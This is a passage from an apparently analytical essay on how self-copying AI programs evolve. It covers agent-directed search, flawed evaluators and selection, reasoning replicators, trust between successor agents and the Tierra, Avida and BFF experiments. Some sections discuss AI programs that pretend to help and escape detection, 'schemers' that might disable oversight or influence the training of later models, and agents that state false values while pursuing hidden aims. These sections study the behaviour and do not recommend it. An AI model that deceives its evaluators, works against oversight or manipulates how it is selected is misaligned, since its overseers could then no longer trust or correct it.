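The evaluator in Lo and Zhao's model also needs knowledge that can't be gained from one generation's results. Just after α has occurred, a variant with f = 0.9 would appear better than one with f = 0.6, which matches the odds. If the evaluator couldn't tell the variants apart and picked one at random, having ten variants would be no better than having one.

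A good evaluator can partly make up for undirected variants. If each variant is as likely to move away from the target as towards it, and the agent rejects any variant that is worse than its current behaviour, the example takes about 10 generations instead of 6.2, with one variant per generation. This is still faster than learning alone. The result agrees with Altenberg's conclusion that search needs knowledge of what succeeds, but that knowledge is now in the evaluator. The calculation makes blind search look more effective than it would be in a program with thousands of interacting parts, which can get worse in far more ways. Here there are only two directions to try, and the size of each step still shrinks with the remaining gap.

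### Adapting to the wrong target

An evaluator may be confidently wrong, and AI systems have exploited flawed evaluations in practice. Lo and Zhao therefore replace p_new with a mistaken target, p̃, for search, evaluation and learning, while selection still depends on real outcomes. They prove three things:

1. Measured against the evaluator's target, the searching lineage improves exactly as fast as before, and more variants still speed it up.
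2. Its true regret does not approach zero. It approaches R(p̃), the regret of a lineage that has settled on the mistaken target.
3. The whole population's true regret does approach zero, because the adapted lineage eventually takes over. The long-run rate is 2R(p̃), however many variants the other lineage tries.

Suppose the true optimum is 0.60 and the evaluator's target is 0.55. The searching lineage gets close to 0.55 within a few generations, which cuts its regret from 0.081 to about 0.005. By the evaluator's measure, there is then almost nothing left to improve. Only selection can reduce the remaining regret, at a long-run rate of about 0.01 per generation, so it halves roughly every 68 generations.

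Even that slow rate applies only once the adapted lineage is common. If it starts at one program in 10,000, it takes roughly 1,800 generations to reach half the population, compared with about 115 when the other lineage does not improve. The total growth lost is eventually the same in both cases, because the survivors descend from the same rare programs, but the loss is spread over a far longer period when the other lineage also improves.

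Selection corrects larger errors more easily. With a target of 0.30, the searching lineage's regret would rise to 0.19, and selection would eventually halve the population's regret about every two generations. Selection on real outcomes therefore protects well against large mistakes in evaluation but poorly against subtle ones.

The theorem also requires that some lineage already behaves correctly and never comes under the evaluator's influence. If a company trained all its programs towards the same flawed target, no such lineage would remain for selection to favour.

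### When people decide which copies survive

Selection in the wrong-target theorem always favors what truly succeeds. In the coevolution paper, Lo and Zhao study AI programs whose reproduction depends partly on people's responses. Each program either helps people, which reduces its normal reproduction by a fraction c, or puts everything into replicating itself. Occasionally a failure hits all copies in a lineage at once, and people restore copies that helped.

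Helping can then act as insurance. Let p now be the probability of such a failure in each generation. If people restore only the helpful copies and the programs cannot restore themselves, the lineage grows fastest when a share p/c of its copies help (or all of them, if p exceeds c). If failures occur in 2% of generations and helping reduces a copy's reproduction by 10% (c = 0.1), that share is 20%. In this example, the share falls to zero once the programs can restore about a fifth as much on their own as people would restore.

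As a penalty, people might also make fewer copies of programs they judge to be unhelpful. In one example, Lo and Zhao assume that helping reduces reproduction by 10%, pretending to help reduces it by 15%, and evaluators misjudge 10% of honest cases. The table shows growth relative to a program with no such reductions or penalties.

| Reduction in copies for a program judged unhelpful | Openly unhelpful | Genuinely helpful | Pretending |
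|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.910 | 0.891 | 0.850 |
| 30% | 0.730 | 0.873 | 0.850 |
| 90% | 0.190 | 0.819 | 0.850 |

A weak penalty favours openly unhelpful programs, and a moderate one favours helpful programs. A severe penalty favours pretence, because evaluators in the model sometimes punish helpful programs by mistake but never catch pretenders. If they caught pretenders as often as they wrongly punished helpful programs, pretenders would do worse than helpful programs at every level of penalty, and helpful programs would win even at 90%. The example therefore supports better detection more strongly than lighter penalties.

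### The agent's one decision

The agent in agent-directed evolution decides only how many variants to try. If speed is the only goal, it should try as many as possible, although each additional variant helps less. When ρ is 0.5, even an unlimited number of variants can close no more than half the gap in one round of search, and going from ten variants to twenty saves only about 0.2 generations. When ρ is 1, the gain has no upper limit but grows only with the logarithm of the number of variants.

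If variants cost something, Lo and Zhao have the agent minimise

(1 + cn) / (long-run rate)

where c is now the cost of one variant relative to a round of learning. With c = 0.05 and λ = 0.10, the best number of variants is nine when ρ is 1, five when it is 0.5 and three when it is 0.2. When ρ is 0.005, the agent should not search at all. On harder problems, then, it pays to search less, because each attempt achieves less for the same price. Faster learners should also search less: at ρ = 0.5, raising λ to 0.6 lowers the best number from five to two.

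The same formula applies to speed if the agent has to test its variants one after another. If each test took three times as long as a round of learning, search would be slightly slower than learning alone. The published ranking is based on the number of generations, not on how long each one takes.

Choosing n to lower future costs is a modest form of foresight, but the agent chooses only once and knows λ, ρ and c in advance. Those values never change, so a better-adapted agent is no better at designing its successors. In Harris's model, by contrast, descendants can inherit a different ability to design. Lo and Zhao illustrate speed-first search with the roughly 10,000 agents that OpenAI ran simultaneously on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. They attribute that scale to the computing resources committed to the effort, so it is a better example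 of extensive search than of an agent controlling its own evolution.

A program does not control its own reproduction. It leaves m descendants if its action succeeds, whether or not more copies would be useful, and none if the action fails. It cannot make fewer copies when memory is scarce, make extra copies before an expected shock, or adopt a behaviour because the evaluator will favour it.

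## What no model yet contains: replicators that reason about selection

An agent that anticipated what its rivals would do and what would happen to its own copies would change both Q and F in the equations of evolution. Its conclusions would affect Q by influencing which successors it designs, and F by influencing how many descendants it leaves.

### The general form

A theory of such agents would still count descendants, so it could keep the form of the selection-mutation model:

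y(t+1) = Q(y, b, a) F(y, b, a) y(t)

As before, y lists the number of replicators of each type at time t. Their forecasts at that time are b, and their actions are a. A forecast normally affects fitness only through the actions it leads to, but it could affect fitness directly if, for example, a developer read an agent's plans before deciding whether to run more copies of it.

The equation needs two more rules, one for how each type forms its forecasts and one for how it chooses actions based on them. Without these rules, we could choose Q and F to fit any history, and the equation would predict no more than Price's does. The rules are hard to write because the forecasts are about future values of y, which depend on what everyone does in response to their forecasts.

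Existing models avoid this circularity by leaving out some of the arguments. The table includes evolutionary game theory, in which a type's fitness depends on how common the other types are.

| Model | What Q depends on | What F depends on | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection-mutation model | The parent's type | The parent's type | Population, forecasts, actions |
| Guided variation | The parent's trait and a fixed target | Nothing, in the basic version | Population, forecasts, actions |
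| Evolutionary game theory | Nothing, in the basic version: copying is exact | The parent's type and the present population | Forecasts, chosen actions |
| Harris | The parent program's code | The value people place on each program | Population, forecasts, actions |
| Lo and Zhao | The parent's behaviour, a target and the number of variants tried | An action drawn with an inherited probability, and a random environment | Population, forecasts of others' behaviour |

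### Designs that respond to rivals

Suppose a legal market and a medical market each pay for 100 new programs per generation, shared equally among the programs that serve that market. If 90 programs do legal work and 10 do medical work, each legal program leaves about 1.1 descendants and each medical program leaves 10. If every program copies itself exactly, the next generation has 100 programs in each market, and the numbers stay the same after that.

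Suppose that the programs design their descendants for whichever market pays better at the moment. All 200 descendants will be medical programs, which share a budget that supports only 100, while the legal budget goes unspent. The legal market is now empty, so those programs design all 100 of their descendants for it. From then on, the whole population switches markets every generation, at half the size it could have. In Harris's terms, medical work "survives" because its share of the population keeps returning to 100%, but it does not "prosper", which would require its share to stay above some minimum.

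Designers who correctly forecast one another's choices would put 100 programs in each market, which here requires no redesign. The designers' skill, their aim and the starting population are the same in both cases. The difference in forecasts alone changes Q from exact copying to a complete switch.

Evolutionary game theory handles the version with exact copying well. In some of its models, individuals imitate successful rivals or choose the best response to the current population, which would reproduce the switching. But in its standard models, no individual predicts what the others will do next.

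### Forecasts that fulfil themselves

Economists have a way to model agents that anticipate how a population will behave. In *An Approach to Equilibrium Selection*, Matsui and Matsuyama model a large population of rational players who meet at random and try to maximise their discounted payoffs over time. Each player can change actions only occasionally, so it has to consider how the others will behave until its next opportunity. A perfect-foresight path is a future in which everyone's choices are best given that future, so if everyone expects it, their choices bring it about.

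For example, suppose two players who both choose A receive 2 each, two who both choose B receive 1 each, and players who choose differently receive nothing. If a share x of the population chooses A, a player receives 2x on average by choosing A and 1 − x by choosing B, so A is better only when x is above one third.

Under blind selection, where payoffs are numbers of descendants, a population that starts at 20% A ends up all B. At the start, A averages 0.4 descendants and B averages 0.8, so A's share drops to 11% in the next generation, then to 3% and then to 0.2%.

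Forecasting players can do better. Oyama, Takahashi and Hofbauer (2003), in *Monotone Methods for Equilibrium Selection under Perfect Foresight Dynamics*, give the value of committing to an action now as

V = (1 + θ) ∫ e^(−(1+θ)s) u(s) ds, for s from 0 to ∞

Here u(s) is the action's average payoff at time s, one unit of time is the average length of a commitment, and θ is the rate at which players discount the future. If everyone who gets a chance to choose picks A, A's share rises as 1 − 0.8e^(−t). With θ = 1, committing to A is then worth 0.93 and committing to B is worth 0.53. Players who expect the others to choose A therefore do better by choosing it too, and the whole population moves to A.

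The same calculation works for any θ up to 4. That limit requires very little patience, since at θ = 4 a payoff delayed by the average length of a commitment counts for only 2% as much as an immediate one.

Patience makes all A possible but does not guarantee it. If the players expect everyone to choose B, with θ = 1, B is worth 0.87 and A 0.27, so they choose B and their forecast also comes true. Foresight can even do harm. Starting from 40% A, blind selection leads to all A, but forecasting players with θ = 1 could end at all B if they all expected it.

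Matsui and Matsuyama did find that, in this game, players with θ of at most 1 can move from all B to all A, but no perfect-foresight path leads back. Oyama and colleagues explain that in two-action coordination games generally, if players are patient enough, the population can move to the risk-dominant outcome but not away from it. The risk-dominant outcome is the one whose action is better for a player who thinks the opponent is equally likely to take either action. Oyama and colleagues also give a game with more players in which two different outcomes can each be reached from any starting point, so the theory does not always single out one outcome.

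*Conformity Traps and the Formation of Independent Judgment* (2026) extends these methods in ways that a theory of replicators would need, applying them to a culture that each generation inherits and then changes according to its forecasts. The method is to conjecture a future, work out what people would do if they expected it, and compare the result with the conjecture. The perfect-foresight paths are the futures for which the two match. If the lowest and highest of these paths lead to the same culture, all the others do too; otherwise, the inherited culture alone does not determine what happens next.

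Random shocks can sometimes remove this ambiguity. *The Reverse Big Push* (2026) models firms that choose between using AI to automate work and using it to augment workers. Suppose a public condition drifts at random and can reach some levels where automating is best regardless of what other firms do, and others where augmenting is. Then, among switching rules that respond consistently to that condition, only one is compatible with correct forecasts. A shock common to all AI agents, such as a change in the price of computing, might remove the ambiguity for them too.

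However, payoffs in Matsui and Matsuyama's model do not affect how many descendants a player leaves. Oyama and colleagues note that the model's equations also describe players who leave at random times and hand over to a successor, who makes one permanent choice. Even then, every player has exactly one successor. If payoffs determined the number of successors, the early A players would leave only half as many as the B players when A's share is 20%. Selection would then work against the players whose forecasts were moving the population towards A. A theory of reasoning replicators would have to include both forecasting and selection.

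Perfect foresight is also a strong assumption, since real agents make mistakes. Oyama and colleagues discuss a weaker version in which players' forecasts can be wrong, as long as each player expects the others to behave rationally too. Lo and Zhao cite work by economists that models agents who adjust how they learn according to how accurate their forecasts have been. Either approach could provide the missing rule for b.

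### Replicators that change their own fitness

Beavers build dams, and the ponds affect which beavers thrive. Biologists call this niche construction and model it with one equation for the population and another for the environment it alters. The theory does not require a beaver to foresee how a pond will affect selection. An AI agent might foresee such effects and act to bring them about, for example by persuading customers to judge programs on something it does well.

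Whether a change helps an agent's lineage outgrow its rivals depends on who benefits from it. Suppose an agent's lobbying raises every program's growth by 5% per generation but reduces the growth of the agent's own lineage by 2%. The population grows faster, but the agent's lineage halves in size relative to its rivals after about 34 generations. If only its own copies received the 5% increase, with the same 2% reduction, the lineage would double relative to its rivals in about 24 generations. An agent that understood this would look for changes that favour its own lineage, even if other changes would help the population more.

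People would also respond, but the evaluators in Harris's model of deception never become more suspicious. If they could change their criteria after discovering a deception, F would depend on programs' past as well as present behavior. An agent would then have to weigh the descendants it gains from a deception against those it would lose if people found out. Game theory has many models of such contests between a fixed set of players, but a theory of replicators would also have to let the number of players on each side grow or shrink with the results.

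### Merged and borrowed code

Harris's tree excludes merged programs, but population genetics already has models with two parents. If programs could merge, Q would need a column for each pair of parents instead of one for each parent. For 1,000 programs, that would be 499,500 columns, not counting those for programs that reproduce alone.

Merging also undermines the lineage exponent. Suppose one program plans well but writes poor code, and another does the reverse. Alone, each lineage only maintains its size, so both have an exponent of 1. If a merged version's lineage grows by 20% per generation, it will be about 38 times as large after 20 generations. Neither parent could have produced the merged version alone, so a program's long-run prospects depend on which partners are available.

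Borrowing a single component is easier to represent. Harris's equation for the spread of a trait has a term for programs that acquire the trait though their parents lacked it. Suppose 10% of programs have a certain memory module, all programs are equally fit, and 5% of the descendants of programs without the module borrow it. The module's share rises to 14.5% in the next generation and 18.8% in the one after, without selection.

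In practice, a common module is probably easier to find than a rare one. If the chance of borrowing it is half its current share, the module again reaches 14.5% after one generation but 20.7% after two. Q now depends on the population, as in models of infection or of bacteria that pass genes to their neighbours. An agent could also choose a module because it expects the module to work well with its own code. It could take one from a program that has no running copies, much as a plant can grow from a seed that has lain in the soil for years. Models of seed banks include this delay, but they don't include an agent choosing which module to take.

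### What counts as one descendant

People or programs can separately copy at least three parts of an AI agent: its weights, its instructions, and any notes it keeps between tasks. Suppose that over one month, a developer starts 1,000 new instances with the same weights, customers reuse the agent's instructions in 50 of them, and three receive its notes. The agent has 1,000, 50 or three descendants, depending on whether the theorist counts copies of its weights, instructions or notes.

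Population geneticists face a similar problem because parents pass on genes in changing combinations. They track how common each gene is and how often certain genes occur together. If there are 10 sets of weights, 100 sets of instructions and 1,000 sets of notes, a complete table would list a million types of agent. If the parts combine at random, 1,110 frequencies are enough, one for each part. Real agents probably fall in between, because some notes make sense only alongside certain instructions.

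The genetic rules for which parts are inherited together stay roughly constant from one generation to the next. An agent could decide what to pass on separately for each copy, perhaps sending its notes to a copy that will continue its work but not to one that will check the work independently. A model of such agents would then include inheritance among the agent's actions instead of treating it as a fixed process.

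Counting only the part that spreads fastest can give the wrong forecast. In *On Evolved Values*, the economist Robin Hanson (2021) gives the example of someone whose actions make the colour purple more popular. If using purple does not help the person's other habits spread, and those habits lose out to rivals, purple will eventually stop spreading too. Similarly, an agent's notes may be popular for a while, but if only its weights produce such notes, their supply depends on those weights.

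### Generations of no fixed length

In Harris's model, each program can appear in only one generation, and Lo and Zhao's programs all reproduce at the same time. A real program might copy itself after a minute or after a year, so fitness per generation can be misleading. Suppose program A leaves two copies after one day and then stops copying itself, while program B leaves three copies after two days and then does the same. B has the higher fitness per generation, but after ten days A has 1,024 descendants and B has 243.

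Demographers solve this problem with the Euler–Lotka equation. If m(τ) is the number of copies a program makes at age τ, its lineage's growth factor per day, λ, satisfies

Σ m(τ)λ^(−τ) = 1

This gives a factor of 2 for A and about 1.73 for B.

The equation takes the schedule of copying as given, but an agent with foresight could choose when to copy itself. Suppose an agent can afford ten machines today, or twenty next month if the price halves. Waiting is better if ten copies started today would grow to fewer than twenty by then. But if many agents wait for the same price cut, their demand may keep the price high. The best schedule then depends on the other agents' forecasts as well as the agent's own age and budget.

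### Whether foresight weakens selection among values

If replicators can reason about selection, their ultimate aims may matter less to their success. Suppose one lineage wants only to make as many copies of itself as possible, while another wants to prove theorems. A short-sighted theorem-prover would use part of its computing power for proofs from the start and fall behind. A far-sighted one would first copy itself as fast as its rival, because growing would let it prove more theorems later. Almost any long-term aim gives a reason to acquire resources, so lineages with different aims might have nearly the same fitness.

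If a lineage's growth rate is lower than its rival's by δ per period, its size relative to the rival after t periods is e^(−δt) times its initial value. For example, if both could grow at a rate of 1 per period but one diverts 5% of that growth to its aim, its relative size after 60 periods is e^(−3), or about 5%, of what it was. If it postpones all such spending, its relative size doesn't shrink until it begins to spend.

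The aim takes up some storage, but this could slow the lineage's growth very little. If it slows growth by one billionth per period, the lineage would take about 700 million periods to fall to half its relative size. Growth might well end before then because nothing was left to claim.

Selection would still favor patience. At a growth rate of 1, resources multiply by about 2.7 per period, so an agent that preferred one theorem now to 2.7 theorems next period would start spending immediately and fall behind. A patient lineage would grow just as well with a cruel aim as with a benevolent one, so patience doesn't guarantee kindness.

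The argument also requires that the agent can postpone its aim while it grows. An agent that wants to prove theorems can do that later, but one that refuses to deceive people has to accept any disadvantage of honesty throughout its growth. Caution may be a disadvantage too, because an agent that cares a great deal about the distant future may hesitate to take risks that a more reckless rival accepts.

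Postponement also helps little if the lineage can never safely stop growing. When the theorem-prover finally spends its resources, rivals that are still growing may overtake it or seize what it has. The argument is therefore strongest where growth has a natural limit and lineages can defend what they hold.

### Selection for wanting descendants

Hanson (2003), by contrast, argued in a mailing-list post against the idea that advanced life would choose not to spread. He expected that evolution would continue unless someone gained unified control over the universe, and that the preferences that lasted would be those that produced the most progeny.

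Hanson's 2021 essay builds on this to predict that, with enough further selection, our descendants, biological or artificial, will know explicitly that they value having more descendants. Evolution has given people a confused collection of habits and desires that tended to produce descendants in their ancestors' environments. A simple, abstract aim would help our descendants work out what to do in new and varied environments, where inherited habits might fail.

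Hanson thinks rules about reproduction would not prevent this. If a government decided who could reproduce, selection would favour those who gained influence over it. The only escape Hanson sees is to stop or nearly stop evolution, which would require a strong government over the whole civilisation and would risk slow decay. But according to a note added to the essay, there may be many stable outcomes, and in some of them maximising reproduction might also serve other values, though such an outcome could be hard to maintain.

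Hanson later partly withdrew the prediction. In *More On Evolved Values*, he compares the conscious mind to a press secretary who manages how the rest of the mind appears to others. An agent might still represent the aim of long-term evolutionary influence internally, but it would publicly declare other values to attract allies. Different agents would declare different values to show which coalitions they supported. The more closely others could monitor an agent's decisions, the less its declared values could differ from its real priorities.

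Hanson's argument is strong against short-sighted agents but weaker against far-sighted ones. An agent that wants to prove theorems needs resources, so it too can reason abstractly about how to have more descendants. Wanting descendants for their own sake gives an advantage only if the theorem-prover makes more mistakes, spends effort working out that it should grow, or starts spending resources on theorems too early. If these problems slow its growth by 0.001 per period, then after 60 periods its relative size is still 94% of what it was at the start, but after 3,000 it is only 5%. Which argument is right therefore depends largely on how much other aims slow growth and whether competition lasts long enough for that to matter, though the argument for postponement also requires competition to end.

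Both arguments also depend on lineages competing freely. *The Selfish Machine* challenges AI researcher Dan Hendrycks's similar claim that natural selection will give AI systems drives for self-preservation and dominance. It argues that evolution becomes less typically Darwinian as intelligent agents direct more of it from above, and compares the development of AI to domestication. If people choose which systems to copy, the traits that spread depend on what those people want. This weakens Hanson's prediction while people keep control, though AI systems could still benefit from influencing their choices.

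### Trusting a successor

A lineage that postpones pursuing its aim for 60 periods needs its descendants to keep that aim. An agent could check an exact copy of itself, but a successor that is better at reasoning will do things its parent can't predict.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied a version of this problem in 2013. Their agent acts only when it can prove that an action is acceptable, and it wants to build a successor that follows the same rule and uses the same proof system. The agent knows that the successor will act only after finding a proof. To approve the successor in advance, the agent must also conclude that whatever the successor proves is true.

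A theorem by the logician Martin Löb prevents a parent from trusting, in general, whatever a successor with the same proof system proves. A proof system strong enough to do arithmetic can prove "if this system proves X, then X is true" only when it can already prove X. The parent would therefore have to find each proof itself, which defeats the purpose of building a better reasoner. It could trust a successor with a weaker proof system, but each generation would then be able to prove less than the one before. Technical workarounds exist, but they have odd side effects, such as an agent that believes a standard theory of mathematics is inconsistent.

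Agents that reason with probabilities may avoid Löb's obstacle. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches results for agents that maximise expected utility. It defines one agent as trusting another if the first would not prefer to modify the second when given the chance. A set of properties "tiles" if an agent that has them always trusts its later selves, so the properties persist.

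Demski and colleagues' simplest theorem concerns an agent that chooses, all at once, how it will respond to every possible situation. For any plan that includes self-modification, there is another plan with the same outward behaviour and no self-modification. If only outward behaviour affects the agent's utility, the two plans are equally good, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. They find this unsatisfying, because an agent that has already decided everything has no need to trust its later self. They endorse Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's "Vingean Principle", which requires that an agent be able to trust its successor even when it cannot predict what the successor will do.

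An agent that chooses one action at a time comes closer to meeting that requirement, but it can fail to coordinate with itself. In one example, an agent chooses between a red and a green button twice, and its memory of the first choice is erased before the second. It receives $10 for green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing otherwise. If it expects its other choice to be red, it will choose red too. It would then gain by rewriting itself into an agent that makes both choices together. The theorem for this kind of agent has to assume that such problems never arise.

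Both theorems assume that the world is "fair", meaning that an agent's success depends on what it does and not on how it is built. A world that penalised programs written in C++ but not in Python would be unfair. Populations of replicators are often unfair. If two programs give identical answers but one costs half as much to run, the same budget pays for twice as many copies of the cheaper one. The more expensive program then has a reason to redesign itself even if it fully trusts its own decisions. So the theorems describe when an agent would want successors like itself, but not whether those successors would spread.

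### Motives that get themselves selected

The behavioural selection model addresses the spread of motives more directly. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* describes it as a way to predict which motives will drive an AI system once it is in use. The model treats a motive as one of many "cognitive patterns" that might control the system's actions during training. Those actions can cause the pattern to keep its influence after training, and patterns whose actions have this effect are the most likely to remain.

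Three quite different kinds of motive could do equally well:

- A fitness-seeker wants to be selected, or wants something closely tied to selection, such as a high reward.
- A schemer has some other long-term aim and seeks selection because it will bring the power to pursue that aim later.
- A kludge is a collection of narrower habits, such as flattering users, that happened to succeed in training.

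The fitness-seeker resembles the descendants that Hanson predicts, and the schemer resembles the lineage that postpones its spending. A kludge needs no foresight. In the ideal case, all three behave identically in training because they all do whatever gets selected. Their fitnesses are then equal, so selection cannot change their proportions. If training produces 90 kludges for every 10 schemers, selecting for behaviour alone will leave that ratio unchanged.

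The three kinds of system could behave very differently once people use them. A schemer might disable oversight or influence the training of later models, while a kludge tuned to its training tasks is unlikely to carry out an unfamiliar plan competently. Cheating on tests is weak evidence about a system's motive, because all three would cheat if cheating were rewarded.

The model takes the selection process as given, so it does not cover agents that design their successors or change the selection criteria. It also leaves out the possibility that AI systems revise their motives by reflecting on them, which the same post suggests could turn out to be the main influence on what they want. The post draws a comparison with humans, many of whose motives come from culture and not directly from natural selection. According to the post, AI motives will probably also change during use, particularly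 if AI systems remember more, communicate better between copies and deliberately control what they learn.

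## Experiments with programs that copy themselves without planning

Since about 1990, researchers have run populations of self-copying programs in which variation comes from chance errors. They can set the error rate, record every descendant and restart from the same point, so these populations are good for testing the equations of evolution when variation is blind.

### Parasites in Tierra

Unlike VENUS, which started from random code, Tierra started from a program that already worked. *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991) describes a simulated computer with memory for 60,000 instructions, into which the biologist Ray put a single self-copying program 80 instructions long. The program searches for the patterns that mark its beginning and end, and subtracts one address from the other to find its length. It then reserves a memory block of that size, copies itself into the block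 one instruction at a time and releases the copy. Each program has its own simulated processor, and the processors take turns running briefly.

After Tierra has executed about 400,000 instructions, some 375 programs and their unfinished copies fill 80% of its memory. A routine called the reaper then starts deleting programs. It generally deletes the oldest first, but programs that cause errors move up the queue. Ray usually set copying to flip one bit for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied, so between one in 12 and one in 31 copies of the original program contained an error. Such errors almost always break ordinary machine code. Ray therefore gave Tierra only 32 instructions and let programs find pieces of code by matching patterns instead of by exact address. Nothing in the system scores the programs, which compete only for memory and processor time.

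A single flipped bit could produce a parasite. In Ray's example, the flip turns the pattern that marks the start of the copying routine into the one that marks the end of the program. The program then measures its length as 45 instructions and copies only that much of itself, leaving out the copying routine. The short descendant cannot copy itself on its own. But Tierra lets programs run each other's code, though not overwrite it, so the descendant can use a neighbour's copying routine. It also has less to copy than its neighbour.

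When parasites become common, many of them have no host within reach. Their failed searches count as errors, so the reaper deletes these parasites and the hosts recover. Ray compares this cycle to that of predators and prey. In longer runs, some 79-instruction programs resisted the parasites, and a 51-instruction parasite overcame that resistance. Other programs captured a parasite's processor and used it to copy themselves instead of the parasite.

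The selection-mutation model with fixed fitnesses cannot produce these cycles, because a parasite's fitness depends on how many hosts surround it. The transmission kernel Q also varied with the population, since parasites copied inaccurately and moved pieces of code between programs. Tierra shows that fitness and Q can depend on the population even when no program reasons, though reasoning about rivals would also create this dependence.

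### Rewards for logic in Avida

Avida, a later platform, adds explicit rewards. Its programs also copy themselves with errors and compete for space and processor time. In *Evolvability tradeoffs in emergent digital replicators* (2015), they can use 26 different instructions. *Evolution of genome size in asexual populations* (2015) describes a version with a grid of 60 by 60 cells and at most one program per cell, which limits the population to 3,600.

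In Avida, a program that performs logic operations on numbers earns extra processor time, which lets it copy itself faster. One such operation is AND, which compares two numbers bit by bit and returns a 1 only where both have a 1. Lenski, Ofria, Pennock and Adami studied how complex functions evolve under such rewards in *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003). An environment that rewards nine operations became Avida's default. The starting program in *Is information a selectable trait?* (2014) could copy itself but couldn't perform any of the nine, though evolved populations can acquire all of them.

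Mutations in Avida are blind, in that none is more likely to occur because it would complete an operation. But programs also earn processor time for easier operations, so selection can preserve a program that has solved part of a harder problem. Avida's designers therefore supply some of the direction through the rewards they set.

### Survival of the flattest

Two of Ray's communities died out after their programs had grown about tenfold. Ray had not lowered the error rate, so programs of 700 to 1,400 instructions would have acquired about 0.3 to 1.4 errors per copy at the usual settings. He suggests that probably none of the programs could still reproduce reliably.

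Even at error rates that a population can survive, types on a low, broad fitness peak may outgrow those on a tall, narrow one. Wilke and colleagues named this effect "survival of the flattest" in 2001, after experiments in Avida in which slower replicators whose mutants still worked outcompeted faster ones.

One can derive Harris's formula for long-run growth on such a peak as follows, where h is its height, s its width, d the number of dimensions and σ the typical size of a mutation:

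1. Let the population be spread around the peak in a bell curve with variance v in each dimension. Selection favours the types near the top, which narrows the variance to vs²/(v + s²).
2. Mutation then adds σ². The spread stops changing when v = vs²/(v + s²) + σ².
3. Write w for v/s² and ν for σ²/s². The condition becomes w² = ν(1 + w), so w = (ν + √(ν² + 4ν))/2.
4. The mean fitness of a population with that spread is h/(1 + w)^(d/2), which is its long-run growth factor.

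The earlier example had a narrow peak of height 10 and a broad peak half as high but ten times as wide. In two dimensions, if a typical mutation is a tenth of the narrow peak's width, a population on the narrow peak multiplies by 9.0 per generation and one on the broad peak by 5.0. Once typical mutations reach about 80% of the narrow peak's width, the population on the broad peak grows faster. The heights of the peaks stay the same, so a forecast based on fitness alone would miss this reversal.

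Sanjuán, Cuevas and colleagues (2007), in *Selection for Robustness in Mutagenized RNA Viruses*, tested the idea on two populations of vesicular stomatitis virus grown in the same kind of hamster cells for about 100 generations. Population A then contained the fastest-growing viruses but also many that grew very poorly, while most of population B had middling fitness. Under normal conditions, A outgrew B. When the researchers added 5-fluorouracil, a chemical that causes mutations, B did steadily better as the dose rose and outgrew A above about 30 micrograms per millilitre. A second chemical also shifted the balance toward B.

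The researchers also had to show that B tolerated mutations better than A, rather than simply avoiding them. They grew 24 separate lines from each population, keeping each line so small that selection could do little to remove harmful mutations. They estimated that the average harmful mutation reduced fitness by 0.443 in A but only 0.061 in B, while the rates of harmful mutation did not differ significantly. DNA copies of the viruses' genes also supported tolerance over avoidance, since B carried more mutations than A both with and without the chemical.

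A common simplification cannot explain why B won. It is a classical formula in which a population's mean fitness depends on its best type and on how often harmful mutations occur, but not on how harmful they are. Sanjuán and colleagues also ran 1,000 simulated competitions using only the fitness of individual viruses, and these wrongly predicted that A would win even with the chemical present. The full selection-mutation model can explain the reversal because Q records which types the descendants become. However, the experiment tested only the direction of the effect, as nobody measured the two peaks and used them to predict the dose at which B would overtake A.

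The effect has appeared in other systems too. *On the possible role of robustness in the evolution of infectious diseases* describes an experiment with two viroids, tiny RNA molecules that infect plants. The more fragile viroid outcompeted the more robust one under normal conditions but lost to it under ultraviolet light, which causes mutations. In *Self-replicating artificial neural networks give rise to universal evolutionary dynamics*, lethal mutations became rarer as a population of neural networks evolved at a high mutation rate.

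*The relationship between the error catastrophe, survival of the flattest* treats tolerance of mutations as one component of fitness, so it rejects the idea that survival of the flattest is an exception to survival of the fittest. If fitness means only the number of descendants in the next generation, the slow type is less fit, and its advantage comes from Q. Both descriptions give the same forecast. Harris's lineage exponent avoids the dispute because it measures long-run growth, which depends on both the number of descendants and Q.

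### When copying has to arise by itself

Tierra and Avida usually begin with a hand-written replicator. *Computational Life* (Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2024) instead begins with 131,072 random programs of 64 bytes each, in a minimal language where only 10 of the 256 byte values are instructions. In each round, the system pairs programs at random, joins each pair end to end, runs the result and separates the halves. Programs can overwrite themselves and their partners, and nothing rewards copying.

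In experiments by Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, replicators took over in 40% of 1,000 runs within 16,000 rounds. They took over about as often when the researchers switched off random mutation. They took over within the first 128 rounds in only three of 1,000 runs, so replicators were probably seldom present at the start. The researchers concluded that replicators arise mostly because programs modify themselves and each other.

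A follow-up from the same Google team (Knierim, Versari and colleagues, 2026) undermines part of that conclusion. The 2024 experiments detected replicators only once they had taken over, when the population became repetitive and therefore easy to compress. In *BFF*, the team built a detector for individual replicators. It runs a program with random partners through five rounds of copying and checks whether the results agree. The team then compared interacting programs with programs made from random bytes.

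| How the programs arise | Average number tested before the first replicator |
|---|---|
| Interaction between programs | 5 million |
| Random bytes, all values equally likely | 29 million |
| Random bytes, half of them instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, with the value 64 added to the instructions | 94,000 |

Letting programs interact produced replicators faster than drawing uniformly random bytes, but much more slowly than drawing random bytes from a better-chosen mixture. But a replicator can't spread without interaction, because it has no other program to overwrite. Knierim and colleagues also limited how far interacting programs could combine fragments of copied code. Replicators still appeared, but the limits stopped them from taking over. Interaction therefore matters mainly because it lets replicators spread, and is not an especially good way to find them.

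The table also illustrates Altenberg's point that search needs knowledge of what works. The researchers added the value 64 because it helps a program start copying at the right place in its partner, so people, not the programs, partly directed the fastest search in the table.

The choice of language matters even more. In a version of Forth where a single byte can copy itself, replicators took over within 1,000 rounds in almost all of 1,000 runs. None appeared in SUBLEQ, a language with only one instruction. The shortest SUBLEQ replicator that Agüera y Arcas and colleagues could write is 60 bytes long, but a variant that allows a 25-byte replicator also produced none. They suspect that the length of the shortest replicator strongly affects how likely replicators are to appear, though other factors probably matter too.

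The selection-mutation model can describe how a replicator spreads, but not how long the first one takes to appear. Before any program copies itself, the programs have no parents in the usual sense, and there are no descendants to count.

### Copying and problem-solving together

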